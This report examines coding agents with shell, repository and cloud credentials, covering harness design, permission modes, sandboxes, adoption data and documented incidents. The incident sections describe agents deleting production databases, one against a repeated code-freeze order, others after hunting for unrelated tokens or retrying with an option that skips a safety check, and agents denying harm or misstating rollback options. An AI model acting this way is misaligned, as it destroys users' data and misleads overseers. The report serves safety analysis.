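# Coding agents with shell, repository and cloud credentials: what their failures say about catastrophic risk

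## What a coding agent is and what it can reach

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs commands and file edits in a loop to finish a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A developer types a request in plain English, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs the tests and reports the result. It often runs on the developer's machine with the developer's access to code hosts and cloud services, so its commands act on real systems. Some agents have deleted live databases this way. People who study AI risk disagree about what such accidents imply about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and much of the disagreement is about how the agents are set up.

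### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. An ordinary program wrapped around the model, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness works. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

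The model picks each command based only on the text in its prompt, which includes error messages, comments in files and web pages the agent has read. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read so that the agent follows them. The prompt also has a maximum length. When a long session approaches it, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the session can disappear at that step. A user who typed "leave the live database alone" three hours ago can't be sure that the instruction is still in the prompt.

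### Shell, files and credentials

The most important tool is the shell, the text interface through which a user or agent runs any program the account may run. Codex defines its shell tool in a few lines that specify a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. An agent can use it to run compilers and test suites, but also database clients and the command-line programs that create and destroy servers at a cloud provider. Anthropic tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

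Much of what the agent changes outlasts the session. The main example is the repository, which stores a project's code and its history, usually on a service such as GitHub. Code that an agent sends there reaches colleagues and often automated systems that build and release the product. Other files affect the agent's later sessions. Each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, but the harness loads project instructions that the user maintains and the opening part of a memory file that the agent writes as it works. If the agent wrongly noted there on Monday that a database is safe to reset, the note would be in Tuesday's prompt.

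Coding agents can also start work while the user is away. Claude Code's cloud version supports scheduled tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* describes a setting that lets the agent respond when a reviewer comments on a proposed change or an automated check fails, and push a fix by itself.

Claude Code copies each file before editing it, and the user can undo the edit by rewinding to the copy. Rewinding restores only files, so it can't undo a command that changes a remote database or a running deployment.

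A credential is a key, token or saved login that lets its holder act on a service. A developer's machine keeps credentials in environment variables (named values that the shell passes to each program it starts), .env files (plain text files of such values, kept with a project) and the profile files of cloud providers' command-line tools. It also holds access tokens for code hosts. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) classes these credentials as bearer secrets, which means that whoever holds one can use it from any machine for anything it permits.

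Agents also get credentials through tool servers, small programs that connect a model to an outside service using a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that most of these servers take their keys from command-line arguments or environment variables, often set in a configuration file. The official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database did this.

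An often-repeated claim is that, of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% need credentials and 53% rely on static keys, which are long-lived and rarely replaced. Ganesan repeats it from an announcement by the security company Astrix, and it originated in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a post for the same company. The percentages are less reliable than they look. Skverer's team found 5,205 repositories, downloaded only the README file of each, and had a language model classify the text. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to hold real servers, which leaves roughly 3,600, and it's unclear which total the percentages refer to.

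Skverer also thinks the model probably misjudged the yes-or-no question behind the 88%. The breakdown supports that doubt. The 88% consists of 53% for static keys, 8.5% for OAuth (a scheme that can issue short-lived tokens with limited scope), and 26.4% for servers whose README mentions credentials of a kind the model couldn't identify. So the share with an identified credential is a little over 60%, most of it static keys. A README shows what a server's author asks for, not what any given developer has on disk. Ganesan cites more direct evidence of that from the firm GitGuardian, which counted 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were valid. Whatever the exact shares, static keys are clearly a normal way to connect an agent to a service.

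### Why the agent inherits its user's access

Operating systems mostly attach permissions to accounts. When a developer starts an agent in a terminal, the agent and every command it launches run under the developer's account. Unless something restricts it, the agent can read any file the developer can. If the developer has logged in to a cloud provider's command-line tool, the agent can use that login too. The agent has this access by default, and preventing it takes extra work. The cloud service receives a valid token and typically can't distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

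Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, which says a program should get only the access its task requires. An agent that starts with its user's whole account breaks this rule. Its reach, meaning everything its credentials let it read, change or delete whether or not the task needs it, includes all the access the developer has accumulated over years of unrelated work.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes the resulting gap as one between an agent's mandate (what the user's instructions and the organisation's policies support) and its effective authority (what it can actually cause, given its tools, credentials and enforced controls). In the paper's example, a team of three developers had switched off approval of individual commands for their agents, in environments that also held credentials for production databases (those behind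 the live system that customers use). During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. No harm followed, because these were scratch tables that the developers had made themselves and meant to rebuild, but nothing in the setup would have protected a table of customer records. The case is anonymised and comes from a security company, and the paper doesn't present it as evidence of how common the arrangement is. It does show how easily the arrangement comes about, since each setting had an ordinary reason.

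### Permission modes, sandboxes and cloud containers

Vendors limit what an agent can do with two kinds of control. A permission mode determines which of the agent's actions need approval, and from whom or what. A sandbox restricts what a command can do while it runs, and the operating system enforces those restrictions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same distinction for Codex, between what the agent can technically do and when it must stop and ask.

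Claude Code's permission modes differ in how much the agent can do without the user's approval. In manual mode, the user approves most edits, shell commands and network requests. Another mode allows file edits without approval but still requires it for most commands, and a planning mode keeps the agent from editing source code until the user accepts a plan. The least restrictive mode skips almost every check. In auto mode, which falls between these extremes, a second model (the classifier) checks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releases to production and mass deletion of cloud storage, but allows the agent to read .env files and to send a credential to the service it belongs to. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option.

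A permission mode does not by itself change what an approved command can reach. Anthropic notes that even in manual mode, a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

Sandboxes narrow an agent's reach to varying degrees. On a local machine, Codex runs in one by default, with no network access and with writing mostly confined to the project folder. That sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's sandbox has to be turned on by the user. In mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a sandboxed command could still read nearly the whole disk by default, including the folders where developers keep Amazon cloud credentials and SSH keys (files that log a user in to remote machines). Users can block access to those folders in the settings, and the programming blog Arrange Act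 Assert recommends doing that first.

Moving the agent off the developer's machine makes a larger difference to what it can reach. Anthropic's *Cloud environments* explains that each cloud session gets a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the repository, and anything that exists only on the developer's laptop stays there. The real GitHub token also stays outside the virtual machine. The agent uses a limited stand-in, which a proxy replaces with the real token as each request leaves. The proxy blocks attempts to delete branches (parallel versions of the code) and requests to GitHub's programming interface that concern repositories outside the session. OpenAI makes a cloud environment's secrets available while the machine is being prepared and removes them before the agent begins. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a container that cannot reach the user's machine and that the company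 deletes after the session.

Cloud containers have security gaps too. In Anthropic's version, every command the agent runs can read any key that a user stores as an ordinary environment variable. The proxy also doesn't limit which branches a session can update, so if a firm releases its product automatically from the main branch and hasn't protected that branch on GitHub, the agent can still change what customers see.

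### A worked example

The following case is invented. A developer at a small company opens an agent in a local terminal and asks it to fix the login page on staging, the copy of the live system where the team tests changes. The agent requests the page and gets a server error. It reads the server's log and finds that the database rejected a password. The password in the project's .env file has expired. The agent tries to issue a new one with the hosting company's command-line tool, but the tool returns "unauthorized" because the developer's login has lapsed.

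The agent could end the loop here by asking the developer to log in again, but it can also run another command. It searches the developer's home folder for text in the format of the hosting company's tokens and finds one match, in a folder called invoice-report. A colleague created that token a year ago so that a nightly script could read the monthly bill. The agent uses the token to reset the staging password, loads the login page successfully and reports that the job is done.

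In this example, the hosting provider issues only one kind of token, which covers the whole account. A command using that token can list every project the company runs, read the production system's environment variables (including the password to the customer database), shut down any server, or delete any database along with the backups stored beside it. The invoice script only needed to read a bill, and the agent's task only required resetting one password on one staging database. The token still gave the agent control of production, although no one at the company had decided to grant it.

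The agent's search for credentials in this story has real precedents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which an agent met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens without asking. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to block such searches. In manual mode, the developer would have had a chance to refuse, but the final command would have looked harmless because it names the staging database and does what the developer wanted. In a cloud container, the search would have found nothing because the invoice folder was only on the laptop. A token that could only read bills would not have allowed the reset, wherever the agent ran.

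If the agent's last command had deleted the production database, the company might not have survived. That would still be far smaller than what people who worry about AI mean by a catastrophe, which is harm on the scale of mass deaths or enormous economic damage. Anyone arguing from agents like this one to a catastrophe of that kind has to show that an AI system could cause that much harm, that it would do so (by mistake, under an attacker's direction or in pursuit of some goal of its own), and that no person or safeguard would stop it in time.

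## How common these agents are and how closely people watch them

The setup in that example matters more if many people run something like it and if nobody is watching when it goes wrong. A coding agent with a shell, a repository and cloud credentials is probably the most common kind of AI agent that acts on real systems. There is good evidence that coding is the largest single use of agents, but nobody seems to have counted how many coding agents hold cloud credentials, so that part of the claim is an inference.

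### How much agent activity is coding

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build products on its models. Claude classified each call in context by field, risk and human involvement. Nearly 50% of the calls were in software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce came next, each with no more than a few percent.

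The study counts calls, though, and coding takes a lot of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average. A customer service agent might look up an order and reply in two or three calls. If a coding task took ten times as many calls as other tasks, coding would make up half of all calls but only about one task in eleven. But the 50% figure describes the public API, and the February study treated Claude Code as a separate source of data, so coding's share of all Anthropic's agent traffic is probably higher than 50%.

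Anthropic is also only one vendor, and OpenAI's figures make it less clear what "widespread" means. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared use of Codex and ChatGPT over 28 days in May and June 2026. Fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users with organisational accounts. Most of the others used only ChatGPT, which also calls tools. In one week of June, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and 60.3% of Codex turns included a tool call. So by number of users, the most common AI system that uses tools is probably a chatbot that searches the web or runs a short calculation. A chatbot doing that can't normally delete its user's database, so the claim is easier to defend if it covers only agents that can change systems their users depend on.

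Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% were knowledge workers such as analysts, and that group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. Many of these newer users presumably can't judge a shell command when the agent asks them to approve it.

### Public code and developer surveys

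Coding agents often leave traces in a repository, such as guidance files with names like CLAUDE.md and lines that credit the agent as co-author of a commit (a saved set of changes). In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces and estimated that 22.2% to 28.7% had adopted a coding agent by 21 February 2026. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), the same team repeated the search on 12,794 projects created since the end of August 2025. They estimated that 72% to 76% of these had adopted an agent, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects at about the same date.

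These estimates could be too high or too low. Users can turn the traces off, so the search misses some agents. The sample of new projects also leaves out any with fewer than 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code or ten GitHub stars. It includes many tools for building AI agents, whose developers are more likely than most programmers to use a coding agent.

Other counts from GitHub are rougher. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) carried an agent's mark at the end of November. Its figure for October, across 32 programming languages, is 30.1%. Its weekly count for GitHub's Copilot agent fell by 99% in four weeks, which looks more like a broken counter than a collapse in use. Claw Times (2026) reports that GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, put total activity at 275 million commits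 a week, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. That total doesn't separate agents' commits from people's.

Surveys can cover work on private code, which these counts leave out. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. It found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly and 68% daily, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」*. More than half of employed developers who used agents had done over 60% of their development tasks with them in the past month, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

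Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found lower numbers. In its *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of 1,100 respondents said in late April that they used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. In the site's larger annual survey, 65.9% of 17,464 respondents used programming assistants or agents. Libnanews' *Developers* points out that these respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through the site. The gap with JetBrains is partly due to who answered, since the April survey included students, academics and executives. The surveys differ on the level of use, but they all suggest that most developers now use these tools, and the ones with earlier figures show fast growth.

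None of these sources records what the agents can reach, so the nearest evidence is what people ask them to do. In Anthropic's session data, the share of Claude Code sessions spent operating software (deploying it, configuring it, running pipelines or monitoring systems) rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026. An agent almost always needs a credential to deploy to a cloud service. In the February study, when Claude Code stopped work on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12% of the time. Local agents also inherit their users' logins, so probably far more of them can reach a live system than their users intended.

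### Safeguards and irreversible actions

In the February study, about 80% of the sampled calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's labels by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper bounds. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

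Although 0.8% is a small share, it comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample alone. For a rough sense of scale, suppose that each of Codex's 5 million weekly users gave it one instruction a week, and that each instruction set off ten actions, as in Claude Code. If 0.8% of those actions were irreversible, there would be 400,000 irreversible actions a week. Most would be harmless, such as sending an email the user wanted sent. But if one in 10,000 destroyed something valuable, there would be 40 such losses a week. The true figure could be very different, because the 0.8% comes from another company's customers in all fields and many people give far more than one instruction a week.

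The 0.8% could also be too high or too low because the label is sometimes a guess. Whether a deletion is reversible often depends on facts that aren't in the tool call, such as whether a backup exists and where it is, and the model that assigns the label reads only that call and its context.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see how people's habits vary with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

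These two trends are compatible because someone who approves every command can object before it runs, and so has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can object only by stopping it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. And the default at the time was manual approval, so newcomers started there whatever their preference.

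The comparison may also partly reflect differences between users. It covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start.

The interrupt rate is some evidence that people are paying attention, but we can infer little from it about whether they would catch a dangerous command. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping something destructive was not among the common reasons. A deletion can also finish within a second, before even an alert user can stop it.

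Agents are harder to watch when several run at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more at the same time at some point each week. At OpenAI, employees at the 99th percentile of use recently ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, so they can't have watched most of it.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Stopping to ask helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong about which database it is connected to.

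### Approval prompts and the change of default

Manual approval works only if people read the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them. This doesn't prove that people click without looking, since the rate would also be high if nearly all commands were harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they push back when a proposal seems worth reading. In a controlled test by Anthropic, most paid testers approved a planted dangerous command.

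Many users avoid the prompts. The same post reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow more than they seem to. For example, a rule that permits any command starting with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, which can delete files or call a cloud service just as the shell can.

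*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw the same habits. Some users tired of approval prompts and switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. In the company's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command that began with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks off.

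Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they block agents from making unapproved changes. Some of the difference may come from the tools, since GitHub Copilot was the most popular tool in that sample. But the answers don't really conflict with Anthropic's data, because a developer who approves 97% of prompts can truthfully say that the agent makes no unapproved changes.

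Both companies have responded by having a second model handle routine approvals. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

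Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Enterprise and API customers initially had to opt in. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email enterprise administrators before their organisations switched.

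People who read each command carefully lose a check if they accept the new default, though Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. The new default would add a check for people who bypassed every check before, but Claude Code won't switch them automatically. It keeps a default that the user has already chosen and at most asks once about switching.

These approval figures all describe sessions in which somebody could have answered a prompt. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions excluded non-interactive use, such as scheduled runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. A person may still check an agent's work later if the agent submits it as a pull request, but a shell command that changes a live database doesn't go through that review. Amplifying found a human reviewer for 44% of 268 merged agent pull requests in public repositories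 that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars.

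## Documented mishaps: deleted databases and ignored instructions

Several coding agents have deleted live databases while doing routine work, using credentials that users had given them or left within their reach. Most of the data was later recovered, but many news stories describe it as lost, usually because they were published before the recovery. The victims and the vendors give better accounts, though each has a stake in who gets blamed.

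### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform that builds and hosts applications from plain-English requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) reports that he had also told the agent many times to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran commands that wiped the live database anyway. Fortune reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

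The agent could reach the live site's records through its usual database connection, because development and the live site shared a database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically.

Lemkin recovered his data through a rollback (returning the project to an earlier saved state). The agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work, and he believed it at first. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. Masad said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project in one click, and The Stack (2025) noted that Replit's beginner documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes. Neither Lemkin nor Masad mentioned any gap in the restored data, so SaaStr probably lost nothing permanently.

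Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze or whether that instruction was still in the prompt when the agent ran the commands. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for a project Lemkin had quickly built to test the tool. That lowers the stakes, but the case is still the clearest public example of a coding agent acting against a direct, repeated order.

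### Kiro and the outage Amazon disputes

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. According to Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers asked Kiro to make some changes, it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

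In a published rebuttal, Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that was wrong for the person or program using it, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The disruption affected one service, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and calls the newspaper's claim of a second event entirely false. In a statement carried by The Decoder (2026), the company said the outage was in mainland China and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user configures it otherwise.

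The two versions could both be true if an engineer's overly broad permissions let the agent carry out a bad plan. Amazon disputes the cause and the scale, but it doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro deleted an environment, and it calls the interruption "brief" without giving a length. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which implies that an engineer could previously get it without a colleague's approval. Nobody has reported that Kiro broke an instruction, and Amazon says its storage and database services were unaffected.

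### DataTalks.Club and terraform destroy

Alexey Grigorev, whose organisation DataTalks.Club runs online data engineering courses, wrote the fullest account from any victim. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, gives an hour-by-hour timeline of 26 and 27 February 2026.

The accident depended on how Terraform works. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description, and it keeps a state file that lists what it has built. The command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

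Grigorev wanted Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site's setup separate from the course platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that record of what already existed, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run. He then told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

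While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform, but Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it would switch to "terraform destroy" because deleting the resources through Terraform would be cleaner. This seemed logical, so he let it run. The command deleted the servers, the network, the database with two and a half years of students' homework and projects, and the automatic snapshots.

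The agent was using the AWS access it needed for the job, so this case didn't involve a search for credentials either. Whether it broke an instruction is less clear. It deleted far more than the duplicates, but it named the command in advance and Grigorev didn't object. He wrote that the incident was his fault. By his account the agent proposed the command, although a critic quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder's production database, Indian-origin peer slams 'childish' prompt* joked that he had told Claude to destroy his infrastructure and then complained when it did. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the real platform would have survived if the agent hadn't swapped the state files.

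AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows. He still pays about 10% more for AWS because he upgraded his support plan that night to get a faster answer. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The hosting company Railway stored the database. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

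PocketOS founder Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a volume (a block of disk storage). To do that, it needed an API token (a key for sending commands to Railway's servers), and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

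Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited, so every one has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens exist, some limited to a single project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. More importantly, they agree that a token meant for managing domains could delete a production database.

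Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and he quotes a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest backup he could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

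Railway recovered the database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an update from Crane on 27 April confirming the recovery. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back up "with all their data". That claim of a full recovery comes from Railway, which had the most to gain from it. But Crane had been attacking Railway in public and had contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to play down any remaining loss. The permanent loss was probably small or zero, and most of the harm came from several days of disruption at PocketOS and its customers. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, still describes the three months of data as permanently lost.

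Crane says the agent broke its safety rules. The main rule that he and the agent cite forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. Deleting a database volume isn't a git command, so the agent violated the rule's purpose but not its wording. The agent also quoted an order never to guess, which does seem to apply, but an agent can follow that order only if it recognizes that it is guessing. Lemkin had in effect told Replit's agent to leave the production database alone, but nobody had given the PocketOS agent that instruction. The PocketOS case is therefore better evidence that an agent may take a drastic step nobody asked for than that it will defy a specific order.

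Users who delete a volume through Railway's web dashboard have 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent instead sent its request directly to Railway's servers, where such requests took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May.

### Claude Opus 5 and the shadow database

In late July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website within ten minutes. According to Antipov's (2026) retelling on the Russian site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase, and asked it to rework a set of comparison pages. The agent had permission to explore the repository, run commands, and fix problems with the site's content and the database's structure.

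The project used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, and the damage came when the agent ran "prisma migrate diff", which compares two versions of that structure. To make the comparison, Prisma replays the project's past changes in a disposable copy called a shadow database. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's own blog, that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. A user asked to approve the command would have had to recognise the address to spot the danger, because the command appears only to compare two things.

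Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 entries about software tools along with the site's users and their reviews. The agent then stopped to check for damage and, without being asked, told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted the blame.

Claude had broken no instruction. The developer said that Claude, after analysing the repository, had itself suggested the request that led to the deletion. According to Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования*, the developer later restored 96 pages using another company's model and had no backup for only 21, which were easy to generate again. The site had almost no users. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) also records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. All three reports it lists concern one anonymous Reddit post, and one of them gives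 the wrong month.

### Deleted files and Anthropic's internal log

An agent without cloud credentials can still destroy a lot of data by deleting the user's own files, as happened in two cases from August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that an automatic safety measure had switched the session to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion. Both are news stories about individual users, so they deserve less weight than Grigorev's timeline or the PocketOS case, where both victim and vendor gave accounts.

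All the cases above became public because somebody posted about them or talked to a journalist. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and has described three entries. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code host. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, where other people or programs might have been able to read it. In the third, an agent tried to run migrations against a production database. Migrations are the same kind of structural change as in the Prisma case.

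Anthropic has adapted other examples from the log. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been a colleague's. Another agent failed a safety check while deploying software, then tried again with an option that skips the check. A third prepared to post a script on an outside website to share it for debugging, although the script might have been confidential.

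Anthropic blames the three main entries on overeagerness, meaning that the agent took initiative in a way the user didn't intend. The label fits the database case well, but the branch deletion sounds at least as much like a misunderstanding.

Anthropic doesn't report how many incidents the log holds or how much damage any of them did. The examples are still useful because they include failed attempts and mistakes that harmed nobody outside the company, which rarely reach the news. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused to allow or that someone had flagged afterwards. Its engineers say the set is small because a case qualifies only if an agent attempts something dangerous during real work and somebody records it.

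### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Much of the coverage of Replit and PocketOS quotes the agents' explanations. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when some queries came back empty, and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". The agent at PocketOS listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane presents this text as the agent's testimony about what went wrong.

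There is reason to doubt an agent's explanation of its own mistake, because the model generates it from the text of the session. That text includes the earlier commands and messages but no record of the computation that produced a particular command. If it shows a list of rules, a deleted database and an angry user, the model is likely to produce an apology that goes through the rules, whatever led to the deletion. A different question might well have produced a different explanation.

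Agents' statements after an accident are also often wrong on points that people can check. The Replit agent was wrong about the rollback. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, which seems inconsistent with The Stack's description of a quickly made test project. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many reported incidents in simulation and compared the agent's last message with what had happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Nobody had asked those models for a confession, so the figures don't measure how accurate confessions are, but they do show that an agent's own report is a poor way to find out what it did. The agent's reasons are harder for it to report than its actions.

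A confession can still suggest what to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged only to staging. This explanation is believable, and the session log could support it if the agent had earlier described the volume as staging.

An agent's explanation of its action is better evidence of why it acted if it was written beforehand, because an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the action. Before it ran "terraform destroy", Grigorev's agent explained why it preferred that command. The explanation was therefore already in the prompt and could have influenced what the agent did next, though it may not have been the whole cause.

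### What the ROGUE-AI catalogue adds

Individual stories can't show which kinds of failure are common. Wang and colleagues compiled a catalogue of incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an action by any kind of agent caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. They used it for ROGUE-AI, their system for rebuilding reported incidents in simulation. Their searches found 253 incidents. They checked each one against the most detailed source available, such as a company's own analysis or the victim's post, and corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. They left out incidents that they couldn't verify, that didn't result from the agent's own choice, or that couldn't be reproduced without training a model, which left 199.

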